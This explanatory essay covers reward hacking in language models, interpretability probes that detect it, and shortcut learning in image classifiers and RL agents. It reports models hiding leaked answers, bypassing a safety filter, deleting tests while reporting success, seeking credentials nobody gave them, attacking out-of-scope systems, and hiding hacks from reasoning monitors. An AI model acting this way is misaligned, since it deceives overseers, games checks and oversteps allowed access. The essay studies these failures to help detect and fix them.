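When o3 answers, it can draw on activations from when it wrote the plan, but it can also read the plan. Researchers could test whether the text alone is enough by showing the plan to a copy of o3 that didn't write it. If the copy also answers "no" every time, the text is enough, and o3's answers aren't evidence of its state while writing. The ten answers also concerned a single plan, so they measure how consistently o3 judged that plan, not how often it recognizes its hacks.

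A denial is no more reliable. A model might say its conduct was allowed because it represented the conduct as allowed, or because training taught it to describe its own work favourably. To find out what a model represents when it cheats, researchers have to examine its activations at that moment.

### Signs of rule-breaking inside Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model given only to selected partners, describes such an examination. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features for concepts such as rule violation and concealment. They also used an activation verbalizer, an earlier version of the model trained to describe activations in words. The verbalizer can invent details, so they gave more weight to themes it repeated across many tokens. They found that the model often represented its unwanted actions as violations while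 taking them, even when its written reasoning gave no clear sign of this.

In the most informative case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it accidentally ran too broad a search, and the answer appeared in the results. No features related to wrongdoing were active when it wrote the search, but features associated with cheating and privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the answer without disclosing the leak, and presented it in a way meant to avoid suspicion.

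This case compares the model's features at two points minutes apart. If the features had merely responded to the forbidden records as a topic, they should have been active from the start. But they became active just as the model began writing about having the data and about how precise its result could plausibly look, so they may have responded to those words. Anyone who read the reasoning could also have caught the cheating without looking inside the model.

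In another case, a safety filter blocked part of a script and the model wrote a workaround. Features for policy violation and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither. But the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of bypassing a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

A feature for wrongdoing can activate even when the solution is valid. One training task required the model to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool for deleting them. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing became active. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding this solution could teach the model to ignore a restriction that it represented as morally binding.

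It is hard to tell from such cases how often hacking comes with an internal sign of wrongdoing. Anthropic found several of them by searching training records for the strongest 1% of activations of suspicious features. This search could only find hacks in which those features were active. A random sample of hacks, together with honest attempts at the same tasks, would show how often the features are active in each.

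Weakening a feature and strengthening it can both reduce bad behaviour. In one session, the model searched for login credentials that nobody had given it. Weakening a feature for unsafe and risky code made it pursue the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the same feature also reduced the searching, because the model stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour and further strengthening suppressed it. Anthropic suggests that the feature carries both the idea of the action and a negative association with it, so that strengthening it a little makes the idea more prominent and strengthening it further triggers a refusal.

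These experiments show that the feature can influence whether the model misbehaves. Anthropic didn't run a similar test on the training episodes where the verbalizer's output suggested that the model was thinking about its grader. In one of them, the model deleted a test file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's output referred to grading on about 10% of the tokens, but Anthropic found no feature for grader awareness in its sparse autoencoder. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one. The verbalizer's references to grading might also have come from the prompt, which mentioned rewards.

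### What an activation detector detects

Other researchers have built detectors that don't need anyone to interpret each case. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) describe detectors that run while a model is still writing. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen, Llama and Falcon models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on examples of reward hacking and one on ordinary instructions. They then trained classifiers to tell from the activations which version was running.

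The classifiers also worked on models fine-tuned on mixtures of the two kinds of data. Their F1 scores, measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers, were 0.76–0.95. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and missed hacks and false alarms both lower it. The signal was strongest early in the reasoning in Llama and near the end in Qwen.

However, these classifiers learned to detect the effects of fine-tuning on hacks. A model fine-tuned on hacks may differ from one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions in style, length or confidence. None of the labels depended on whether the model represented its own behaviour as cheating, so the classifiers' accuracy does not show whether it did.

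A detector may also add nothing to what the output already shows. One researcher trained the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic problems with a faulty checker that also accepted one particular wrong value, which the prompt gave as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint every time. A probe distinguished hacks from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998, but checking whether the answer matched the hint worked perfectly. Just before the model started writing, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565, so it gave almost no warning.

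The researcher then made the checker require several lines of working, hoping the model would learn a hack that was harder to spot. The model instead learned to do the arithmetic, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The experiments used one tiny model and were each run only once, so they are poor evidence about whether larger models develop subtle hacks. They do illustrate why a probe's score needs to be compared with the output, just as the triage probe's score needed to be compared with the wording of the cases.

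Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, did not train their detector on hacks. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. One sentence in each pair described gaming a measure, such as closing support tickets without fixing anything, and the other described doing the job properly. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, and tested it on the other 20.

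They then trained Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. The shortcut direction separated hacks from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and coding style scored 0.51–0.57. The shortcut direction was derived without any examples of hacks, so this is some evidence that the models represent cheating on tests as a case of something more general. But every hack contained rewritten test code, and the direction may respond to that. Honest attempts that also include test code would be a better control than changes in formality.

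### Knowledge that comes before the cheating

A model might first cheat by chance and learn only later that it is cheating, or it might recognize the loophole before exploiting it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) investigated this by following Qwen2.5-Coder-14B through reinforcement learning on programming problems. The reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. A complete set, not used for the reward, showed which solutions were correct.

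Beigi and colleagues gave the model the same solutions at many points in training. They asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and why the tests might accept a wrong solution. At step 40, the model defended 82% of the hacks as correct and acknowledged that 11% were wrong. By step 200, it defended 14% and acknowledged 74%. The same hack could therefore be a representation failure early in training and a readout failure later. They date the start of frequent cheating to the first of two consecutive checks with a hack rate of at least 25%, which came around step 164.

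The activations changed in a similar order. A direction for judging correctness became detectable around step 22, one for predicting what the tests would accept around step 43, and one for reasoning about loopholes around step 96. The three directions had AUROCs of 0.85–0.90 on new examples. But the researchers measured these activations while asking the model to assess a solution, so the results, like o3's answer to METR's question, show what the model can work out when asked rather than what it represents while writing a hack.

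Their causal test does concern the writing. Deleting all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than deleting random directions did. Accuracy on programming tasks without the faulty tests fell only from 61% to 59%.

This is the opposite of what happened with sycophancy. When Pandey silenced the heads in Gemma that respond to false claims, Gemma agreed with more false claims, so the signal had been helping it resist them. Deleting the signals in Beigi and colleagues' model made it cheat less, so the model had apparently been using what it represented about the tests to cheat. "Readout failure" therefore describes the model's failure to act on what it represented about the task, but not its effective use of what it represented about the grader. But the deletion also increased ordinary failures, so it may partly have weakened the model's ability to satisfy tests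 by any means.

### What the grader can't see

Even if a model represents the difference between a correct solution and a hack, training can't favour the correct one unless the grader can also distinguish them. A program that counts passed tests gives both the same reward if the hack passes every test.

A simple calculation shows how much a grader has to catch. Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability *p* and earns 1 point. A hack also earns 1 point unless the grader catches it, which happens with probability *d* and costs *c* points. Hacking has the higher expected reward when (1 − *d*) − *dc* is greater than *p*, or

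*d* < (1 − *p*)/(1 + *c*)

If a caught hack scores 0, then *c* is 0, and the grader must catch at least 20% of hacks when honest attempts pass 80% of the time, and at least 70% when they pass 30% of the time. If the task is impossible, it must catch all of them. A penalty of 1 point halves these figures. The calculation depends on how often the grader catches hacks and how often honest attempts pass, not on whether the model knows it is cheating.

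Wu and Tang's experiments fit this. On medium and hard problems, both of their models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed. They then tried honest solutions for about 15 training steps, earned little reward, and went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly and never returned to cheating, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer of them and did return. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count in each training step, both models returned to cheating sooner.

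Anthropic found a related effect of training in Claude Mythos Preview. It cut off records of bad behaviour just before the bad action and had the pretrained and fully trained versions of the model continue from there. The fully trained version cheated on tasks more often but took destructive actions slightly less often. In some cases, Anthropic could trace a behaviour to training data that had reinforced very similar behaviour.

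Graders can fail in the same two ways as models. A program that checks only test results lacks the information to detect a hack, while a person or model that reads the code has that information but may still approve the hack. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming tasks for measuring reward hacking, a language model judge was very good at identifying clear-cut hacks, and adding tests hidden from the programming agent improved detection only slightly. Ambiguous cases are harder, and METR found that telling a clever optimization from a hack often took specialist knowledge.

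### Penalizing what the model writes

A grader can also read the model's written reasoning, where models have often described their hacks openly. When METR and OpenAI searched o3's reasoning for signs of cheating, the cases their classifier flagged did discuss cheating. But the model controls what it writes there, so a penalty can change the reasoning while the model keeps hacking.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026; quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the written reasoning too. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In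 a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

If hacks became more common by the same 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, and openly mentioned ones would fall from about 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would come from the model writing less about its hacks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

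If a model's reasoning doesn't mention cheating, that is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't know it is cheating. AISI found that models often didn't discuss their cheating before doing it. One of several possible reasons is that a model may write nothing at all before it acts. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, decides how much to write before each action, and it rarely wrote anything before actions that AISI classed as cheating.

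### When training rewards cheating on a large scale

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers described Hacker-Opus, a model of the same size as Claude Opus. They trained it on 80 production environments (tasks and graders used in real training) that they knew were hackable. They wanted to imitate a training run without the company's usual efforts to prevent hacking.

In simulated security tests, Hacker-Opus attacked systems outside the permitted scope to obtain answer keys. The version it was trained from never made an unauthorized attack in the same simulations. The two versions differ only in the additional training, so that training is a plausible cause. Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in evaluations without a clear grader or where misbehaviour earned no reward, so an ordinary safety test could easily have missed the problem. The researchers describe it as seeking reward within each task, but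 this is a claim about its goals and needs separate tests.

In one simulation, the instructions put everything outside the test off limits, but Hacker-Opus attacked an outside company's systems even after describing them as real. That seems to rule out a misunderstanding of the scope. However, what a model writes about its situation may not match what it represents internally. In about 29% of the records from its main behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested, often without saying so in its output. If Hacker-Opus internally represented the systems as simulated, it would be less clear that it knew it was doing wrong. Probes for test awareness at the moment of the attack could help to settle this.

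### Comparing the repairs

Clearer instructions should help a model that has misunderstood what the user wants. Some of the models in AISI's tests may have misunderstood, since the boundary between permitted and forbidden hacking was easy to mistake there. But clearer instructions did little for o3 on the task where METR tried them, and during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, prompts that asked the model not to escalate its access didn't always work. If the grader still rewards the forbidden action, training works against the instruction.

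Fixing the environment removes the reward for cheating. The table compares this repair directly with others, using Wu and Tang's results for Phi-4-mini. The middle column shows how often each trained model cheated when it could rewrite the tests, and the last shows how many new problems it solved when it could not rewrite the tests.

| Training of Phi-4-mini | Cheated when able to | Problems solved |
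|---|---|---|
| Could rewrite the tests | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Same, with the shortcut direction suppressed | 72.3% | 6.1% |
| Same, with a penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Same, with the shortcut signal reducing the reward | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Couldn't rewrite the tests | 2.5% | 15.2% |

The model that could not rewrite the tests during training did best on both measures, even though it could rewrite them during evaluation. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to tests is generally simpler than changing a model's internal activity, and they gave their models access only to study hacking under controlled conditions. But real environments have loopholes that nobody has noticed. METR suggests using a monitor to find hacks and then patching the scoring program, instead of punishing the model.

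Suppressing the shortcut direction was the least effective repair in the table. The researchers removed the positive part of the direction from the activations while the model generated its training attempts. Wu and Tang suggest that the parameters could still change in ways that bypassed the blocked direction. Jiang's experiments show how that could happen, since a new probe could recover information after the first direction was deleted. The faulty reward also stayed in place, so training still encouraged the model to find another route.

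Using the same direction to change the reward worked much better. For each attempt, Wu and Tang calculate *z*, the number of standard deviations by which its shortcut score exceeds the average for the group of attempts at the same problem. For attempts above the average, the reward *r* becomes

*r*′ = *r* · (1 − *α* · *σ*(*z*))

where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. The paper describes taking the score from the state at the end of the prompt. But all the attempts in a group share a prompt, so their scores would then be identical, and the method can work only if the score comes from the attempts themselves.

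A successful hack earns 3.5 points, and an honest program that runs but fails the tests earns 0.5. For a hack one standard deviation above the average, *σ*(*z*) is 0.73, so its reward falls to 0.94 with *α* = 1, which is still more than the honest failure earns, and to −1.62 with *α* = 2. This probably explains why raising *α* from 1 to 2 cut the rate of cheating from 84.0% to 24.9%. For any attempt above the average, *σ*(*z*) is more than 0.5, so setting *α* to 2 makes any positive reward negative, even for an honest solution. However, the method hardly affected problem-solving in models that had no chance to cheat.

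The judge model did almost as well, with a cheating rate of 31.6%, and needs no access to activations. It evaluates the code itself, which the test score leaves out. Training against any detector can teach a model to evade detection instead of stopping the behaviour. Anthropic monitored features while training Claude Mythos Preview and sometimes fixed problems this revealed, but never used the features directly as a training signal.

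Training with a grader that catches every hack may not remove a model's knowledge of loopholes. When Beigi and colleagues switched their model to the complete tests at step 180, cheating fell from 40% to 6% of attempts within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model's ability to identify and explain hacks barely changed. After 80 steps with the complete tests, they restored the faulty ones, and cheating became frequent again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. They think the retained knowledge is a likely reason. Another possible reason is that the model still cheated in 3% of attempts, so some hacks could be rewarded as soon as the faulty tests returned. Under either explanation, grading has to stay accurate throughout training.

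Steering may be more useful when it makes a model deliberate. Anthropic took sessions in which Claude Mythos Preview had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and replayed them from just before that action. Adding directions for traits such as caution and perfectionism made the model reason more before acting and reduced the destructive actions. Adding directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed had the opposite effect. Extra reasoning gives a model another chance to use what it represents about the risks. But these experiments didn't cover reward hacking, and AISI's records include models that considered whether they were cheating and cheated anyway.

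Developers can also limit the harm from loopholes they have missed by changing the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) explicitly asked for the unwanted behaviour during training, for example by telling the model to write code that merely passes the tests. In four settings, this reduced how much of the behaviour the models learned.

A plausible explanation is that the effect of the reward depends on how the model represents its instructions. Rewarding cheating that the prompt forbids strengthens a tendency to do forbidden things, while rewarding cheating that the prompt requests strengthens obedience, so the model should cheat less once the request is gone. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, a model that learned to hack in real coding environments also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. Presenting the hacks as acceptable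 during training prevented this wider misbehavior, although the model still learned to hack.

According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic already uses the technique in training Claude, as a backstop for hacks it fails to detect. The technique works best as a backstop because it doesn't improve the grader, so the model still earns reward for hacks during training and gets less practice at solving the problems honestly.

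## Image classifiers that rely on the background

A classifier can generalize wrongly even when every label in its training data is correct, because two different rules may fit the same labels. In image classifiers, researchers can directly test whether these errors are representation failures or readout failures. They freeze the layers that process the image and retrain only the last layer, which turns the network's final state into an answer.

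The standard dataset for this test is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind have the matching background:

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
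|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of these 4,795 images (95%) right but every image wrong in two of the four groups. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 image network in the ordinary way, its accuracy on new images averaged 97.3% but was only 60.0% in the worst group. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, so waterbirds on land account for 1.2% of the average.

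The network got every training image right, including the exceptions. It had apparently memorized some of them without learning a rule that worked on new images.

### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) started with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it on Waterbirds. They then froze every layer except the last. The frozen layers turn each image into 2,048 numbers, and they fitted a new last layer to these numbers using about 500 held-out images, divided equally among the four groups. Worst-group accuracy on test images rose from 74.9% to 92.9%.

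Like the retrained digit rows in the counting experiments, the new layer is a linear probe of the final state. Its success means that the frozen layers already represented the kind of bird and that most of the original errors were readout failures. The network could not have learned to recognize birds from the 500 images alone, since training all the layers from scratch on them gave a worst-group accuracy of only 35.6%.

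In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues took an ordinarily trained network and, without retraining it, tested it with the test birds placed on a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, so the original last layer could evidently use the bird when there was no land or water behind it. They also found that an image's score was roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose positive scores mean "waterbird", a gull contributes 2 and a forest contributes −3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the gull as a landbird. On grey, the score is about 2, so the network correctly classifies it as a waterbird.

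### What the balanced images add

The Waterbirds training set would contain only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land if its 240 exceptions were removed. The same images and labels could then be used to train a background classifier. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on such data, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when answers were scored by bird type and 36.1% when they were scored by background type. The networks had used both features, and the data did not determine which one the label referred to.

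In the balanced images, the background no longer predicts the label, so the images show which of the features already represented should determine the answer. New data can therefore repair a readout failure. However, the repair lowers accuracy when the old correlation still holds. Average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages of training. Some earlier studies had reported that retraining helped even when the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training set, which would mean that the procedure itself corrects the bias. Those successes came mainly from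 methods that had balanced the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples the network got wrong.

Hill and colleagues also found that, for data with a given balance, retraining the last layer on it worked about as well as training the whole network on it. If unbalanced data had badly damaged the representation, training the whole network on balanced data should have worked better.

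In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion about group DRO, a training objective that minimizes the loss on the worst group. On Waterbirds, group DRO gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After last-layer retraining, the accuracies were 90.0% for group DRO and 91.1% for ordinary training. Group DRO had mostly improved how the last layer weighted the features rather than the features themselves.

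### Where the bird features came from

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test with frozen layers that had been trained in different ways. They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognize blond hair. About 94% of the blond people are women, so a classifier can use gender as a shortcut. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after last-layer retraining.

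| Training of the frozen layers | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the full dataset | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| ImageNet, then the dataset without minority groups | 31.9% → 89.9% | 21.7% → 89.0% |
| The full dataset only | 6.9% → 53.9% | 39.8% → 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% after | 73.1% after |

The paper concludes that ordinary training learns the intended features even when the network relies on others. The Waterbirds results are weaker evidence for this than they first appear. A network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% with a new last layer, so most of the useful bird features came from ImageNet, which includes many bird species. Without ImageNet pretraining, retraining the last layer reached only 53.9%, which points to a representation failure. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the small training set.

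CelebA is better evidence for their conclusion. It has 162,770 training images, and a network that learned from them alone reached 85.0% after retraining.

### When a network barely learns the harder feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset of images that each place a handwritten digit, which is easy to learn, above a photograph, which is harder. Both predict the label, because a 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four kinds of network learned to classify these images perfectly. Swapping the photographs at random had no effect on their answers, but swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. A network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% right, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

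Shah and colleagues call this preference simplicity bias. It can persist even when the simplest feature is less reliable than the others. In one artificial dataset, the simplest feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and each of the others allowed 100%, but small networks relied only on the simplest one. They fitted more than 98% of the training examples but scored about 95% on new ones.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a mechanism that could produce this result. Once a network can classify an example using one feature, that example provides little signal for learning another. With the usual loss for two classes, the strength of the training signal from an example is

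1/(1 + e^*m*)

where *m* is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. At the start, *m* is about 0 and the signal is 0.5. If the digit alone raises *m* to 5, the signal falls to 0.007, about 75 times weaker, before the network has learned much about cars and trucks. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the term, showed how frequent features can starve rarer ones in this way. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves for a simple two-layer network that training can quickly strengthen the misleading feature while hardly changing the response to the intended one.

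In that case, last-layer retraining should fail. The frozen layers would pass on too little information about the photograph for a new last layer to recover it, and the retrained network should be no more accurate on balanced images than one that never trained on the photographs. The repair would have to change the earlier layers, for instance by including more exceptions in the original training data or by pretraining on photographs. Even if retraining fails, though, a different readout might still recover the information, as with any failed probe (*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, 2026).

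Shah and colleagues measured only which features the networks' answers depended on. Kirichenko and colleagues tested last-layer retraining on the same kind of dataset, where the easy feature was a digit and the hard feature was a photograph, an item of clothing or a second digit. As a control, they retrained the last layer of a network that had learned only the easy digits.

When the easy digit always matched the label, the original networks scored 0% in their worst group. Retraining raised this to 99% for the second digit, compared with 92.5% for the control. For clothing, accuracy after retraining was about the same as the control's 92.1%, so it is poor evidence that the network had learned anything about clothes. For photographs, it was close to the control's 61.4%, as expected from a representation failure. But when the easy digit matched the label only 99% of the time, the retrained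 networks did nearly as well as one trained on the harder feature alone, even for photographs, so a few exceptions were enough for the network to represent that feature.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why exceptions matter. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule and a list of corrections. Suppose describing the background rule takes 100 bits and the bird rule 1,000. If the background rule gives the wrong label for 5% of images, its corrections add about 0.29 bits per image, so the bird rule gives a shorter total description after about 3,100 images. With 1% exceptions, this takes about 11,100 images, and with none it never happens. Real networks don't follow this calculation exactly, but it shows why more data may help only if the data include exceptions.

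The order in which a network learns features also matters. *Representation biases* (2025) reviews experiments in which networks pretrained on the hard feature represented the easy and hard features more equally. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method for finding networks that don't ignore the photographs in Shah and colleagues' dataset. Networks can therefore learn from the photographs, although ordinary training tends to produce ones that ignore them.

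### How far the damage extends

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, dispute the idea that the last layer is the main problem. Their method divides the extra error caused by misleading data into two parts:

*E*(skewed) − *E*(clean) = [*E*(skewed) − *E*(retrained)] + [*E*(retrained) − *E*(clean)]

*E*(skewed) is the error of a network trained on data with a shortcut, and *E*(clean) is the error of one trained on data without it. *E*(retrained) is the error of a network whose earlier layers learned from skewed data and whose last layer learned from clean data. The difference *E*(skewed) − *E*(retrained) measures readout failure, and *E*(retrained) − *E*(clean) measures what the earlier layers have lost. If the three errors are 30%, 10% and 12%, the readout accounts for 18 of the 20 percentage points of extra error.

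Tsoy and Konstantinov made the same division at different depths in four kinds of network, using Waterbirds, CelebA and images with misleading watermarks. No single block of layers accounted for the whole effect. Early layers mainly made the shortcut easier to use, while deeper layers mainly lost the intended features. This kind of error is a readout failure relative to an early layer and partly a representation failure relative to a later one.

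Their version of Waterbirds had a stronger shortcut, which may explain part of the disagreement. Exceptions made up roughly 3% or 0.4% of its images, compared with 5% in the original. The earlier layers can't have caused much loss in the original version, because Kirichenko and colleagues' retrained network reached 92.9%, while a network trained on balanced backgrounds from the start reached 91.9%.

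Texture is a clearer example of the limits of last-layer retraining. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, an ordinary ImageNet network follows the shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images with altered textures. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. The frozen layers contained some usable information about shape, but most of the increase required new features or a readout more complex than a weighted sum.

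*SpurAudio* (2026) found signs that audio classifiers rely on background noise, starting from the first layer. This shows that the shortcut is available early, but not that the classifiers have lost information about the sound they were supposed to identify.

### Text classifiers and reward models

Last-layer retraining also works on some text classifiers. Kirichenko and colleagues applied it to BERT, an early language model, which they had trained to detect toxic comments. Mentions of groups such as women or Muslims were more common in the toxic comments, so the model could use them as a shortcut. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1%, and from 8.4% to 66.5% when the training data contained no exceptions to the shortcut.

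*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to five reward models, which score replies so that developers can train language models to produce better ones. On average, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% when the right answer began with an expression of uncertainty. An older model favoured long answers. The developers of several newer models had selected training data to remove that preference, and those models penalized long correct answers.

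Fein and colleagues found a direction for each bias and deleted it from the final state just before the step that computes the reward. If that step multiplies the state *h* by a list of weights *w*, deleting a direction *p* of length 1 is the same as changing the weights:

*w* · [*h* − (*h · p*)*p*] = *h* · [*w* − (*w · p*)*p*]

The method is therefore a restricted form of last-layer retraining. It reduced the biases related to length, uncertainty and the order of answers without significantly lowering accuracy on a general test. These biases were at least partly readout failures, since the frozen state still contained the information needed to rank the answers better.

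Sycophancy and a preference for the style of particular language models persisted after the deletion. This may be because the signal for agreement is spread over many directions, or because the reward model doesn't represent correctness separately from agreement. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reduced sensitivity to sycophantic cues by changing how a reward model represents replies. But success at retraining earlier layers doesn't show that training only a new last layer would have failed.

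Choosing balanced data is harder for reward models than for bird classifiers, because a longer reply is sometimes better, whereas the background never determines the kind of bird. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which two ways of reducing the preference for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer reply. The paper also argues that correcting one bias can shift training pressure onto others.

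The evidence now supports using last-layer retraining as a diagnostic test, but it doesn't support the general claim that networks learn the intended features anyway. Whether they do depends on pretraining, how many exceptions the training data contain, and how hard the features are to learn. For sycophancy in reward models, a fuller test would retrain all the weights of the last layer, with the rest of the model frozen, on pairs of replies in which the correct one agrees with the user half the time. If the model then ranked correct replies first on new questions, and the same procedure failed on its pretrained base model, its earlier training would have taught it to represent correctness without making the reward depend on it.

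## Misgeneralized goals: the agent that ignored the coin

The Waterbirds networks learned to use the background because it nearly always matched the label. An agent that learns from rewards can acquire the wrong goal in the same way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin always lay at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

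The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps and then moved the coin to random places it could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This differs from reward hacking because the reward matched what the designers intended and the agent now earned less of it.

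Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and ran to the end, and higher shares reduced it further. Even at 2%, ignoring the coin would lower an agent's average training reward only slightly. Suppose an agent that ignores coins still bumps into 60% of the randomly placed ones. It then misses the coin in 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8% of levels, which lowers its average reward by 0.08 points out of 10.

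### A wrong goal or a missing skill

An agent might also miss a coin because it can't collect it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) therefore applies the term only when the model's behaviour in the new situation fits a different goal and the model is still capable of the intended one. The paper counts a model as capable of a task if it needs little tuning to perform the task well, compared with the training needed to learn it from scratch.

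One example shows both a failure of skill and a misgeneralized goal. An agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each time, and loses points for visiting a wrong one. In training, it often has a partner that visits the spheres in the right order, and it learns to follow. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of skill. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

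Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for whether behaviour is goal-directed. It asks whether

*p*(path | goal-seeker) > *p*(path | device)

where the left side averages over agents with many possible goals and the right side averages over many fixed rules for reacting to what is directly ahead. They tried it on artificial paths through a grid. For paths that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the probability that a goal-seeker had produced them was 0.9999. For paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route, it was 0.07. The test doesn't check whether the agent could have pursued the intended goal, which is what Shah and colleagues add.

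The capability requirement is harder to apply to CoinRun than it seems. The agent can run and jump, but collecting a coin also requires locating it. If the network doesn't encode where the coin is, the agent lacks part of the skill too. Whether it counts as capable then depends on how quickly it could learn to find coins.

### Does the network encode the coin?

The agent's network might not encode the coin's position at all, which would be a representation failure. It might instead encode the position but ignore it, or use it too weakly to overcome the habit of running right. Either would be a readout failure.

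The agent's behaviour shows how much the coin influences it, but not why. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost as much reward when the coin was invisible, so it was collecting coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues found that the coin had a small influence, because their agent missed it somewhat less often than it would have if the coin were invisible. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an agent in *CoinRun* that collected 59.1% of moved coins, compared with 55.5% for a policy of moving right and jumping at random. The agent could have gained that difference entirely by avoiding monsters and pits.

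Evidence from inside the network suggests a representation failure. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies a CoinRun agent that can ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after the agent had made a mistake. Further investigation suggested that this state did not represent the coin at all. That would explain the late requests, because moving the coin wouldn't make the state look unusual until the agent reached the end of the level and found no coin.

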